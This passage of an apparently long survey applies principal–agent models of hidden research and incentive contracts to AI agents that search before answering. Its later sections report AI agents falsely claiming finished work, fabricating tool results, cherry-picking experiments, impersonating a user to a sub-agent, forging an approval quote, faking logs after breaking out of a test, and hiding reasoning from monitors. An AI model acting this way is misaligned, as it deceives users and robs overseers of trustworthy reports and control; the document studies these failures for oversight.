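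She learns nothing about the product from silence, however long it lasts. This follows from the assumptions that genuine good and bad news arrive at the same rate and that the startup has no private information about which is coming. If proof of success usually came sooner than proof of failure, a long silence would be evidence against the product, as in the example at the start of this section.

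Boleslavsky finds that the investor would gain by committing to act on any good news that arrives within the four years, as long as fakers are not too common. The startup would then have no reason to fake good news before the last moment, so all earlier news would be genuine.

### An adviser that avoids being judged

A long silence may have nothing to do with research. In *Endogenous Vindication*, a reworked version of a 2025 paper, Lukyanov and Vlasova study an adviser, such as an engineer, whose certificate a client needs before carrying out a project. The engineer assesses each new project at no cost and can withhold a favourable certificate but not fake one. Nobody, including the engineer, knows how able the engineer is. The public judges this from the results of certified projects, and the engineer's wages for other work depend on that judgement.

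In this model the client supplies the effort, which affects how much a failure reveals about the engineer's ability. Suppose a favourable assessment is right 90% of the time if the engineer is able and 60% of the time otherwise, and the two are equally likely. A success raises the chance that the engineer is able from 0.5 to 0.6, however hard the client worked. If the client's effort gives a sound project a 50% chance of success, a failure lowers the chance that the engineer is able from 0.5 to 0.44. If the effort gives it an 80% chance, a failure lowers it to 0.35, because poor execution is a less likely explanation.

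If it becomes easier for clients to work hard, they do more work, so each certified project is more valuable but a failure does more harm to the engineer's reputation. Lukyanov and Vlasova show that an engineer who dislikes income risk may then stop certifying projects altogether. They prove that this can happen for a range of parameter values, but they don't show that it usually does.

A client who knows that the engineer withholds every certificate learns nothing from the silence about the project or the engineer's ability. This assumes that able and less able engineers reach favourable assessments equally often. Otherwise, the engineer's private assessments would reveal something about the engineer's ability, and the model would no longer apply.

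The silence can last forever if the public has no other way to judge the engineer. If there is instead a 5% chance each period of a public report on the engineer's other work, an engineer who starts out unwilling to certify anything will take at least 20 periods on average to certify a project that a client carries out. Even when such reports are too rare to change the engineer's initial choices, they eventually reveal the engineer's ability, and an able engineer starts certifying again. The public can then infer from the wait how long the engineer's reputation took to change, but not how much research went into the certificate.

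## Can payment or demands for proof bring hidden learning out?

A chief executive who wants good research could pay the banker for it directly. But she sees only the report, so the payment has to depend on something she can observe.

If the principal bases payment only on the message, the banker does no research. Suppose she pays $20,000 for "buy" and $10,000 for "don't buy". The banker can say "buy" at once and collect $20,000, and research couldn't earn more. Paying the same for both messages doesn't help either, because the banker can then pick one at random. But payment can work if she later learns the true state and pays only for correct reports.

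### What a correct report has to earn

The following example is a new calculation. The target firm is equally likely to be good or bad. Research costs the banker 3 and gives the right answer with probability 0.8. The banker cares only about money, and the chief executive pays a prize w if the banker's report turns out to be right.

With a prize of w, the banker earns 0.8w − 3 on average if it does the research and 0.5w if it guesses. Research is worthwhile only if 0.3w is at least 3, so the prize must be at least 10. With a prize of 10, the banker receives 8 on average and keeps 5 after paying for the research, the same as it would earn by guessing. Economists call this 5 a *rent*. The chief executive pays 8 on average, so she should offer the prize only if the information is worth at least that much to her.

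She can also use the size of the prize to interpret the report. If the prize is above 10, she can infer that the banker did the research and is right 80% of the time. If it is below 10, the report is a guess.

The banker earns a rent because the chief executive can't fine it for being wrong. If the banker had to put down a deposit of 5, it would gain 5 when right and lose 5 when wrong. Guessing would then earn nothing on average, and research would earn 3, just enough to cover its cost. The models in this section rule out deposits by assuming that the principal can't take money from the adviser.

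When one state is more likely, the principal should pay more for a correct report of the less likely state. Suppose the firm is good with probability 0.7. A single prize for any correct report would have to be 30, because the banker could be right 70% of the time by always saying "good", and the banker's rent would be 21. With prizes of 7.1 for a correct "good" and 16.7 for a correct "bad", either guess earns 5 on average, and the rent is again 5.

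Prizes can also offset a bias. Suppose the odds are equal again, the banker earns a fee of 6 if the chief executive buys, and she follows its advice. With prizes of 10, the banker would earn 11 by saying "buy" without research and only 8 by doing the research. She can remove this advantage by paying 4 for a correct "buy" and 16 for a correct "don't buy". Her average spending on prizes is still 8.

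### Testing over several periods

Research often takes several rounds, which gives the adviser more ways to cheat. In *A principal–agent model of sequential testing* (Gerardi and Maestri, 2012), a drug company hires scientists to find out whether a new drug has a side effect. The scientists can secretly run one test per period. Each test has a fixed probability of finding conclusive evidence of the side effect if it exists, and finds nothing if it doesn't. The work ends when the scientists report the side effect or reach a deadline. The company then sells the drug, with or without a warning, and eventually learns whether the side effect exists.

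In the cheapest contract, the company pays only if the scientists' final report turns out to be right. The payments have to prevent three kinds of cheating:

1. **Guessing.** The scientists could claim at the start to have found the side effect. They get nothing if the claim proves false, but it might be true. To make honest testing as attractive as this guess, the company also has to pay for a correct report that there is no side effect.
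2. **Skipping a test.** The scientists could skip a test and say that it found nothing. They would then be more optimistic than the company thinks, because a real test that found nothing would have been bad news. Later prizes are therefore worth more to them than to an honest team.
3. **Delaying a report.** The scientists could sit on a discovery to collect a larger prize later. The prize can rise over time, but no faster than the rate at which they discount the future.

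Gerardi and Maestri prove that any contract that prevents these also prevents every combination of them. The table applies their formulas to a case with no discounting, where a side effect exists with probability 0.5 and each test costs 1 and detects the side effect, if it exists, half the time.

| Maximum number of tests | Prize for correctly reporting the side effect | Prize for correctly reporting none | Average cost of testing | Scientists' rent | Rent if the company could check findings |
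|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 1.75 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 2.38 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 18 | 7 | 2.94 | 9 | 5.5 |

The rent grows quickly because the scientists need the largest prize to run the last test. After three tests have found nothing, the chance that the side effect exists is 1 in 9, and the chance that a fourth test finds it is 1 in 18, so the prize has to be 18 to cover the cost of that test. The company has to offer the same prize from the start, or the scientists would hold back early discoveries. Allowing a fourth test adds 0.56 to the average cost of testing but 4 to the rent. The company therefore never allows more tests than it would if it could watch the testing, and it may allow far fewer.

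The last column shows what proof is worth. If the scientists had to show their evidence, they could no longer guess, and the company would not have to pay for a report of no side effect. The rent disappears with one test, but more than half of it remains with four, because the scientists could still skip tests.

Better tests can make the rent larger. If each test detected the side effect 90% of the time, the rent with two tests would be 6.1 instead of 3. After one test had found nothing, a second would be very unlikely to find the side effect, so the scientists would need a large prize to run it. That prize would tempt them to skip the first test.

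### One final report or running updates

In the table, the prize for finding the side effect does not depend on when the scientists find it, so the company could base their pay on a single report at the end. In *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn*, Li and Libgober (2023) ask when one final report motivates an adviser as well as reports along the way. Their forecaster studies in secret whether an event will happen and can make at most one informative finding. The principal can offer a limited reward, such as a recommendation, and wants a forecaster who finds nothing to keep working for as long as possible.

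One final report is enough if finding nothing leaves the forecaster's belief unchanged, if every finding settles the question, or if only one kind of finding is possible. The drug tests meet the last two conditions.

A contract with running reports can do better than one with a single final report when findings may point either way without settling the question. In one numerical example, the event has a 2/3 chance of happening and the forecaster can work for up to ten periods. If each period of work costs between 4.1% and 4.9% of the full reward, a contract with running reports can keep the forecaster working for all ten periods, but one with a single final report cannot.

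Running reports have the advantage because the principal can see when each one arrives. The principal can then offer generous terms for an early finding that the event is unlikely, and less generous terms for a later one. With one final report, a forecaster that made such a finding late could claim the early terms without the principal knowing. Offering better terms for later findings would not work under either system, because the forecaster could stop working and wait for the better terms.

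### Paying for a close estimate

When the report is a number, such as the value of a firm, the principal has to decide how close to the truth it must be to earn payment. Wu (2026), in *Incentivizing Information Acquisition*, studies a principal with a fixed budget that she can't spend on anything else. The adviser secretly chooses how precise his estimate will be, and the principal wants it to be as precise as possible. Wu proves that, for most common error distributions, including the normal, she can do no better than to pay the whole budget if the estimate is within a set distance of the truth, and nothing otherwise. This holds whatever precision costs the adviser.

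If the distance is too wide, careless work will often win the prize, and if it is too narrow, even careful work will often miss. When errors are normally distributed, the best distance is at least one standard deviation of the adviser's error, so the adviser wins at least 68% of the time. For example, if halving the error doubles the cost of the research, Wu's formulas imply that a banker offered a prize of $1 million would spend about $484,000 on research and keep about $199,000 on average. The adviser has no reason to guess in this model, because the true value could lie anywhere on an unlimited range.

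### Paying for proof or for success

If the adviser can find hard evidence, the principal can pay for the evidence itself. In Zou's model, an expert has a private opinion about which of two states is true and can search for proof of either. Under an optimal contract, the principal pays for proof and nothing for silence. The expert's effort depends on how much more the expert earns with proof than without, so paying for silence would cost the principal more without producing more effort.

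Zou first considers a buyer who knows the expert's opinion but can't see its effort. The buyer loses 1 from a wrong decision, and an effort of q costs the expert kq²/2. To get this effort, the buyer must pay kq² on average, twice the expert's cost. If the less likely state has probability 0.3 and k is 0.5, the efficient effort is 0.6, but the buyer pays for only 0.3. The effort the buyer pays for is half the efficient level whenever both levels are below the maximum of 1.

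When the expert's opinion is also private, the buyer has less control over what it looks for. Proof of the less likely state is more useful to her because it would change her decision. But an expert offered equal rewards would look for proof of the state it already believes in, since it is more likely to find that proof. If k is below about 0.10, the buyer accepts this and rewards both kinds of proof equally. The expert then searches so hard that finding nothing can show that its opinion was wrong. If k is higher, she rewards proof of only one state. Above about 0.28, she sometimes pays for a search that could not have changed her decision.

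The principal may also be able to pay for success. Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, studies a scientist developing a drug that may not be viable. Everyone can see a successful trial, but only the scientist sees an earlier finding, such as a promising microscope reading, that proves the drug is viable.

The scientist will hide such a finding if reporting it lowers his pay. In Li's example, a period of work costs the scientist 1 and succeeds with probability 0.5 if the project is viable and 0.1 if it isn't. A scientist who knows that the project is viable will work for a success bonus of 2. If the firm could see the finding, it would offer a bonus of 3.68 for the first three periods and cut it to 2 as soon as the finding arrived. If only the scientist sees the finding, he can keep the higher bonus by not reporting it.

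Li proves that the firm loses nothing by ignoring reports of findings and fixing the bonuses in advance. In the example, the bonuses are 3.57, 3.61 and 3.68 in the first three periods and 2 from then on. A scientist without the finding stops working after the third period, and one who has it continues until he succeeds, so the firm can infer from any later success that the scientist had the finding.

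Demanding proof of the finding would not help the firm. The scientist could still hide the finding when it is hard evidence, so the same contract is optimal.

### Asking for proof without paying

A public authority often can't pay for accurate reports, but it can choose when to ask for evidence. In the United States, a patient's priority for a liver transplant depends on a score that measures how ill they are. Transplant centres have to update the score every seven days for the sickest patients and as rarely as once a year for others, and can also send updates in between. *When to Request Evidence?* (Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Gordon and colleagues, which found that centres promptly report changes that raise a patient's priority and delay reporting changes that lower it.

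In the model, the authority decides on a transplant after two periods, and the patient's condition may change between them. The centre always wants the transplant. Tests reveal the patient's current condition but are costly for both sides.

If the authority asks for a test and receives no result, it can refuse the transplant without working out what the silence means. When tests cost the centre nothing, the authority can't let its decision depend on second-period results it didn't ask for. Otherwise, the centre would test anyway and send only the results that help the patient.

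These invented numbers fit the paper's conditions. At first, 80% of patients are severely ill, and each patient's condition stays the same with probability 0.8. A transplant is worth 1 to the centre, and a correct decision is worth 1 to the authority. A test costs the centre 0.12 and the authority 0.125. In each period, the centre has a 50% chance of learning the patient's condition without a test.

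| | Correct decisions | Tests per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Authority asks for a second-period test only if it has heard nothing, and the centre is honest | 95% | 0.5 |
| Same policy, but the centre does what suits it best | 82% | 1 |
| Authority also asks for a test after a report of severe illness | 99% | 0.9 |

Under the first policy, the centre gains by testing early, reporting only severe illness and then hiding any later improvement. The optimal policy prevents this by requiring a new test after a result that helps the centre's case. It doesn't require one after an unfavourable result, because if the centre finds out that a mildly ill patient has got worse, it will report this without being asked.

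### When nobody learns the truth

Paying for accuracy is harder if the principal never learns the state, or learns it only long after she must pay. Xia (2025), in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, studies a principal who can base payments only on a noisy sign of the state, such as early sales of a new product. With two possible states, she can motivate any research the adviser can do, as long as the sign is at all informative. But the cost can grow without limit as the sign becomes less reliable.

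In the example at the start of this section, suppose the chief executive pays the banker a prize if its report matches a check that is right with probability a, and the check's errors are unrelated to the banker's. A guess matches the check half the time, while a report based on research matches it with probability 0.2 + 0.6a. To make research worthwhile for the banker, the prize must therefore be at least 5/(a − 0.5), which rises quickly as a falls towards 0.5.

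| Chance that the check is right | Smallest prize | Banker's rent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.51 | 500 | 250 |
| 0.5 | No prize is enough | – |

With more than two states, the check's results also have to differ from one state to another. If early sales look the same for a fair product as for an excellent one, the principal can't reward the adviser for learning which it is.

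Wu shows that the principal can check the adviser's estimate against one that only she sees. When errors are normally distributed, an optimal contract pays the adviser a fixed prize if his estimate is close enough to hers. In this version of the model, she has no use for unspent money, so she has no reason to lie about her estimate. If she could keep the money, she would be tempted to claim that the adviser's estimate was not close enough.

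She could also use another adviser's report as the check, an approach Xia traces to Azrieli (2021). Suppose she hires a second banker with the same costs and accuracy, and pays each 16.7 if their reports agree. Each banker is then willing to do the research if they expect the other to. But both would earn more by skipping the research and always saying "buy".

A principal who cannot check the report can still ask for hard evidence, if the research can produce it, or pay for success, if success depends on the state. She can also rely on an adviser that cares about her decision, as in the earlier cheap-talk models. But if the adviser cares only about money and can offer only its word, no payment will make it search.

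## Do these models fit AI systems that search before they answer?

Suppose the chief executive replaces the banker with an AI system. She asks whether the target firm is worth its price, and the system searches the web, opens the firm's filings, runs a valuation in code and writes a report. She doesn't know which filings it opened or how many valuations it ran before settling on one, so its learning is covert in the same sense as the banker's.

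*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that economic models of delegation suit AI systems that hand parts of a task to other AI systems. For the argument to hold, the system doing the work must know things that the one in charge doesn't, and the two must have different goals. The first condition is easy to show. It is harder to identify an AI system's goals, or what a search costs it, because it isn't paid for its work or charged for its searches.

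### What plays the part of cost and bias

Pei's banker pays for its own research. An AI system's research also takes money and time, but the user or the company running the system pays for it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) defines this cost as the price of the text the model processes, plus the cost of waiting for the result and checking it. Only the system's settings or training can give it a reason to search less.

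The simplest case is a cap on the number of tool calls. It works like the limit on experiments in Arieli and Stewart's model, since searching carries no penalty up to the cap and is impossible beyond it. If a developer deducts reward for every search step during training, the deduction corresponds to the research cost in Pei's model. A reward for short answers penalizes length but not searching. Because research is costly, Pei's adviser doesn't look for details it won't report, so it passes on everything it learns. A system trained only to be brief has no such reason to limit its search, so it could learn a great deal and leave most of it out.

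Bias can come from rewards for answers that please or look successful. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* that graders who can't check the work may rate a report that claims to be complete above one that admits a gap, and that training then rewards the claim. They did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts.

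An AI adviser's bias can also come from its user. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that helps staff compare two versions of a product. The staff wanted positive results, and in several sessions the agent suggested ways to get them, such as removing readings from unfavourable days. The banker in the earlier examples wanted a particular decision whatever the chief executive hoped for. If an adviser instead leans towards what she hopes for, she can reduce the problem by not revealing her hopes.

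### What the user cannot see

Rauba and colleagues give three reasons why a supervising system can't see everything its sub-agents know, and all three apply to a human user too. First, each system can take only a limited amount of text into account at once, called its context window, and what a sub-agent has read stays in its own window unless the sub-agent passes it on. Second, a model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set by training, which are very hard to interpret even for someone who can read them. Third, a system may show only part of its reasoning, or none.

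The advisers in the earlier models always remember what they found, but an AI system can lose track of its results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which introduces a model released in September 2026, explains that models in long coding sessions have relied on summaries of their earlier work, and that each summary can leave out why a fix failed. Astra can instead keep notes and search its earlier context windows. An AI system that has forgotten a disappointing valuation may report only the good one without meaning to hide anything.

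A system that delegates is an adviser to the user and a principal to its sub-agents. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can pass on sub-agents' claims without checking them. A system can also mislead its sub-agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a sub-agent that refused to post a code review because the user had not asked it to. Fable 5.1 then started another sub-agent and told it, in the user's name, that the user had written the review. A safeguard blocked the command. Anthropic found this kind of behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored.

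The same search can be covert for the chief executive and overt for the company that built the AI system. OpenAI, for example, monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever customers use it with tools, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

### Do AI systems search less when searching costs more?

The theory predicts that an adviser searches when the search is worth more to it than it costs. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests this in a text game. Each of two agents chooses among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. An agent can't find out which of its own options is unsafe, but the other agent can pay for a query that reveals it and then post a warning. An agent that queries also gives up the chance to earn 0.35 by answering a question of its own.

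In one version, the partner follows a script and the team succeeds if and only if the tested agent makes the query. Success is worth 1 in total, and Malenfant varies the tested agent's share. If a query costs 0.10, the agent gives up 0.45 in total by making it, so it gains only if its share is above 0.45. With a share of 0.40, it loses 0.05 by querying, although the two agents together gain 0.55.

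Each model made 3,015 decisions across nine query costs. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched to querying at close to the predicted share, with average errors of 0.013, 0.030 and 0.024 respectively. Sol never queried when it stood to lose 0.05 by querying, and always did when it stood to gain 0.05.

But Claude Fable 5 made the query in 97.9% of the cases where querying lowered its payoff, and Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3%. Both models correctly identified the choice with the higher payoff every time they were asked. In their written explanations, they sometimes prioritized keeping the teammate from an unsafe choice. A principal who estimated each model's effort from the stated payoffs would be about right for Sol but far too low for Fable 5.

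She could not rely on Fable 5's generosity either. In the full game, where another copy of the model replaced the scripted partner, Fable 5 queried 55.6% of the time when querying was free and only 5.6% of the time when it cost 0.15. So the same model can search more or less than its payoffs suggest, depending on the task setup.

Telling an AI system about incentives may not improve its results. Su ran 240 trials with two AI models on 60 tasks with checkable results. Prompts that appealed to incentives had no detectable effect on success. A policy that gave the models more computing resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. The chief executive can't see or buy a banker's effort directly, so in the earlier models she has to rely on prizes and suspicion. With an AI system, she can often buy more computation by changing a setting.

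### Does more searching mean more learning?

In the model of Argenziano and colleagues, every trial gives the adviser some information, so a principal who knows the number of trials knows how precise the advice is. An AI system's searches vary much more in how informative they are.

Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, measure the value of questions in a version of the game Battleship. One player, the captain, looks for hidden ships and can either fire at a square or ask a yes-or-no question. The other player sees the whole board and answers. To judge a question, the researchers calculate how much its answer should reduce the captain's uncertainty, given the boards that are still possible. If the chance of a true "yes" is p and the answer is wrong with probability ε, the expected gain is

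H(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H(ε)

where H is the entropy of a yes-or-no event in bits, the units used to measure information. With reliable answers, a question that is equally likely to get a yes or a no is worth 1 bit. If the chance of a yes is only 0.1, the question is worth 0.47 bits, and if the captain could already work out the answer, it is worth nothing. If one answer in ten is wrong, even the best question is worth only 0.53 bits.

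Some of the models tested in 2025 often asked questions with no expected value. These made up 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's. Grand and colleagues then had the models propose several questions and used the formula to choose among them, which almost eliminated the worthless ones. With this and similar help in choosing shots, Llama-4-Scout beat GPT-5 in 67% of games at about 1% of GPT-5's cost. Among the 42 human participants, pairs that asked more questions tended to find the ships more accurately. The number of questions is therefore some evidence of learning when people choose their questions sensibly.

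More recent models can also do a lot of work for little gain. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models to forecast the results of other AI models' training runs after seeing the first 20% of each run. In one experiment, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each made 250 forecasts, first from a single prompt and then as agents with files, code and up to twenty turns. A third version added searches of literature and code.

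The agents opened the code and fitted curves to the data. They cost 2 to 5 times as much as a single call, or 4 to 18 times as much with the added searches. Zhao and colleagues score a forecast at 0 if it is no better than repeating the last observed value and at 1 if it is perfect. The extra work changed the score by at most 0.11. Opus 5 improved on one of three types of training run, and Sol did not improve on any.

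Adding the complete curves of three related training runs to Sol's prompt helped much more, reducing its forecasting error by 39%. A chief executive who sees a long list of searches should therefore ask whether any of them could have answered her question.

Good answers are also weak evidence that a system searched. In Malenfant's game, an automated method rewrote the prompt for one model, Muse Spark 1.1. The team's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of agents making queries fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new prompt exploited the fact that the most attractive option was always the unsafe one. When Malenfant changed this pattern, success fell to 12.5% in one variant and to zero in another, a drop that a principal could not have foreseen from the system's record.

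### Claims about work that never happened

Users of AI systems have practical as well as theoretical reasons to be wary of unproven claims about effort. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies users' accounts of failures by AI agents, and 679 of these accounts (10.3%) describe an agent misreporting what it had done. This is a share of complaints, so it doesn't show how often agents misreport their work overall. In a travel-booking test in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent claimed progress on a payment and a reservation that its tools had never confirmed, then added the supposed booking to a calendar.

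Smyth and colleagues measured how often such claims occur when nothing prevents the system from doing the work. They gave 12 models five file-review tasks, such as finding security flaws in a billing service. The files for each task fitted within every model's context window. They counted a file as opened if a tool had shown the system even one line found only in that file. Each model did each task 20 times, except for one model that refused three of the tasks, giving 1,140 runs in total.

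In 774 of these runs (67.9%), the system left at least one file unopened. The report falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, did not mention the gap in 213 and admitted it in 152. The table shows what a user can infer from the report, based on these counts. The calculation is new and assumes that no system that opened every file reported a gap.

| What the user knows | Runs | Share in which the system opened every file |
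|---|---|---|
| The report has not arrived | 1,140 | 32% |
| The report admits a gap | 152 | 0 |
| The report admits no gap | 988 | 37% |

When a report admits no gaps, the chance that the review was complete rises only from 32% to 37%. It would rise to 100% if the systems admitted every gap. An explicit claim of completeness can't raise the chance above 47%, even if every complete review came with such a claim. When the report admits no gaps, the chance is 54% for Claude Fable 5 and 20% for GPT-5.6-terra.

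Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and reviews that falsely claimed to be complete missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for reviews that opened every file. In a separate experiment with six of the models, requiring sub-agents led to more complete reviews. But when a review was still incomplete, the report omitted this in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. The tasks were deliberately demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in everyday work.

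Sometimes an AI system does not know that its search has failed. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) finds that when a tool fails, agents state a value the tool never returned, or invent a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depends almost entirely on whether the software tells the agent about the failure, and agents that are told report it honestly. The manager in Dye's model always knows when there is nothing to report, but an AI system may have to infer this from a reply that gives no sign of failure. Clearer error messages can therefore make its reports more honest.

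That honesty may not extend to every setting. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes tests in which researchers disabled the tools an agent needed to read a file, then checked whether it admitted that it could not do the task. According to Smyth and colleagues' summary, agents concealed the obstacle and reported success.

In tests by their own developers, newer models appear to make fewer false claims. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 falsely claims to have finished a task less often than the company's previous models. OpenAI had Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol each complete the final step of 54,218 past coding tasks in a simulation. An automated monitor flagged minor misbehaviour, which includes overstating success, in 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol.

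Hard evidence is also less reliable here than in most of the earlier models, because an AI system may be able to fake it. Anthropic describes a case in which Fable 5.1 needed a user's approval to delete something and supplied a quotation that the user had never written. In a test by Apollo Research, reported in OpenAI's system card, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified none in 20,000 further runs in which the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do. A principal should therefore prefer evidence directly from its source, such as a filing she downloads herself, to a copy in the system's report.

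### Research agents that report selected results

An AI research agent can mislead with genuine results if it runs many experiments and reports only the best. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes a case study, InnovationEval, in which agents made many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset and disclosed the selection only in passing or not at all. The agents' records showed that they were aware of the practice. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the researchers removed the selection that the rules did not allow.

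Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied a benchmark in which nine agents wrote papers on fifteen open research problems. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed an automated integrity check. To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers checked 256 numerical claims against the agents' files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. This could be carelessness rather than selection, but either way, a reader who sees only the paper can't detect the mismatch.

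The evidence is mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, a 2026 report on two case studies, researchers reviewed the agents' full records and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with attractive claims and dropped them when the results were negative. Seven of the 11 collaborators had expected them to cherry-pick results or try analyses until one looked significant. Two cases can't show how common such honesty is, but they show that agents don't always report selectively when experiments are easy to run.

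When experiments take little effort, it is easier to run many and select a favorable result. If a change to a product has no effect and each comparison has a 5% chance of a false positive, 20 independent comparisons produce at least one false positive 64% of the time. A human analyst might give up after a few. An AI agent can run all 20 with little effort, so its user is close to the case in which the number of tries is unlimited and a single positive result is no evidence that the change works.

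Reading the final report carefully may not reveal bias, because the bias can come from choosing among analyses that are each defensible. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents the same data and question but different personas, and the agents often reached opposing conclusions in line with their assigned beliefs. On an immigration dataset that 42 human teams had also analysed, the agents reproduced 72% of the gap between human researchers with different ideologies. Independent AI reviewers approved the methods of 86% of the agents' reports, and a majority of human experts approved 78%.

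### What a log can settle

A log of tool calls can make a covert search overt. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) gives the example of a system that reports finding three emails from Alice about a deadline. For this to be true, the system must have called the email service, the service must have returned three emails, and the emails must be about the deadline. A receipt from the service could confirm the first two points, but the third depends on how the system interpreted the emails.

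A log also has to connect each claim to the right piece of work. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that a test that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of the numbers taken from the wrong source. They built a stricter checker that also compares the text around a number with the experiment it came from. Human reviewers could trace 78 of the 85 claims it certified, but it certified only 23% of all claims, and most of the rest were traceable too. A failed check is therefore a reason for the principal to look more closely, but only weak evidence that a claim is untraceable, much as silence is only mildly bad news from an adviser whose searches often fail.

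Logs are reliable only if the system can't alter them. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. At least 96 of about 1,300 records showed clear signs of faked tool calls, and the agents had expected the scorer to read those records. An agent would find it harder to rewrite a log kept by the email service or the database than one in its own workspace.

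Researchers can also design a test so that selection shows up in the results. In one test from *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), an AI research system has to log every trial it runs. The testers arrange the scores so that the candidate that does best in training and validation does worst in the final test, and the one that does worst in training and validation does best. A system that chooses its candidate before looking at the final scores will report a poor result, so a system that reports a good result probably looked at those scores before choosing.

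In several of the earlier models, watching an adviser gives it less reason to search. Reading an AI system's log after a run has finished does not change the system, but using logs to assign rewards during training can change how the next version behaves.

### When written reasoning misleads

Many AI systems write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning can show what a list of tool calls can't, such as whether the system discarded a valuation because it was faulty or because it was low. But it is only useful if it reflects what the system is doing. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite two 2023 studies showing that it does not always do so, even when a model has no incentive to deceive.

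Training could make the problem worse. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts, or by taking them without mentioning them. Either way, its reasoning would mention fewer shortcuts, so someone who read only the reasoning could not tell whether the model was taking fewer.

An AI system's written reasoning resembles an adviser's private notes as long as training does not reward or penalise what the reasoning contains. Once training penalises certain words in it, the reasoning becomes more like cheap talk.

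Reasoning may also become less revealing as models improve. OpenAI found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. The evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests that pushed it to do so. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 controls its written reasoning more reliably than most earlier Anthropic models, and took this as weak evidence that the reasoning may become harder to monitor.

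It can be difficult to tell a lack of effort from a lack of ability without seeing a model's reasoning. OpenAI notes that a monitor that sees only a model's actions may be unable to tell whether a poor result was deliberate. The chief executive may therefore be unable to tell whether a system looked hard for problems in the accounts and found none, or chose searches that were unlikely to find any.

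### What response time shows

A banker can imitate a slow study by waiting, but an AI system's response time is hard to interpret even when the system spends all of it computing. In Su's model, response time is proportional to the depth of thinking multiplied by a factor for the size of the model. If a small model takes one second per step and a large one takes three, a 30-second wait could mean 30 steps by the small model or 10 by the large one.

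Models run at different speeds. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Fable 5 is significantly slower and more expensive than Opus 4.8. Response time also depends on the hardware, how many other people are using the system, and how much reasoning the user asked for. Sub-agents make response time even harder to interpret, because ten searching at once can do more in a minute than a single system.

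If the user knows the system's maximum speed, response time still limits how much the system could have done before answering. An answer that arrives before the system could have opened the firm's accounts can't rest on a fresh reading of them. A slow answer shows much less. The amount of text processed measures computation better than time does, but as Zhao and colleagues' forecasts show, a system can do a lot of computation and learn very little.

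### An adviser that need not play an equilibrium

In the earlier models, the principal's conjecture about effort is correct because the adviser does what is best for itself, given how she will respond. Training does not guarantee that an AI system will do the same. Its behavior comes from the rewards it received in training and may not suit its current situation.

Smyth and colleagues' second explanation for false claims illustrates the problem. If the tasks in training were easy enough that models always finished them, a model that had learned to finish its work would earn the same rewards as one that had learned to say it had finished. The difference would appear only when a user set a longer task, and by then the false claim might not benefit the system.

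When an adviser's effort is secret, a principal who is suspicious of silence gives a strategic adviser a reason to search harder. This is one of the theory's more helpful effects, but it is weaker with an AI system. A chief executive who privately distrusts the system's silence gives it no such reason, because her beliefs don't reach the model unless she puts them in the prompt. Her suspicion can matter later if the developer responds to customers by training the next version differently.

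The grader used in training may therefore match the theory's principal better than the user does. Anthropic found that at the start of one stage of Fable 5.1's training, in most long coding tasks, the model reasoned about how its work would be graded, even though the prompt had not mentioned a grader. Anthropic does not think the model gamed the grader in most of these cases. But a model that learns what graders can and can't see is in much the same position as an adviser who researches in secret.

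Unlike the banker's client, the user can run the same system on the same question many times. If the system reported the best of ten noisy results as though it were typical, new runs would usually give lower results. Repeated runs can therefore show whether the original result was unusual, though not exactly what happened in the original run.

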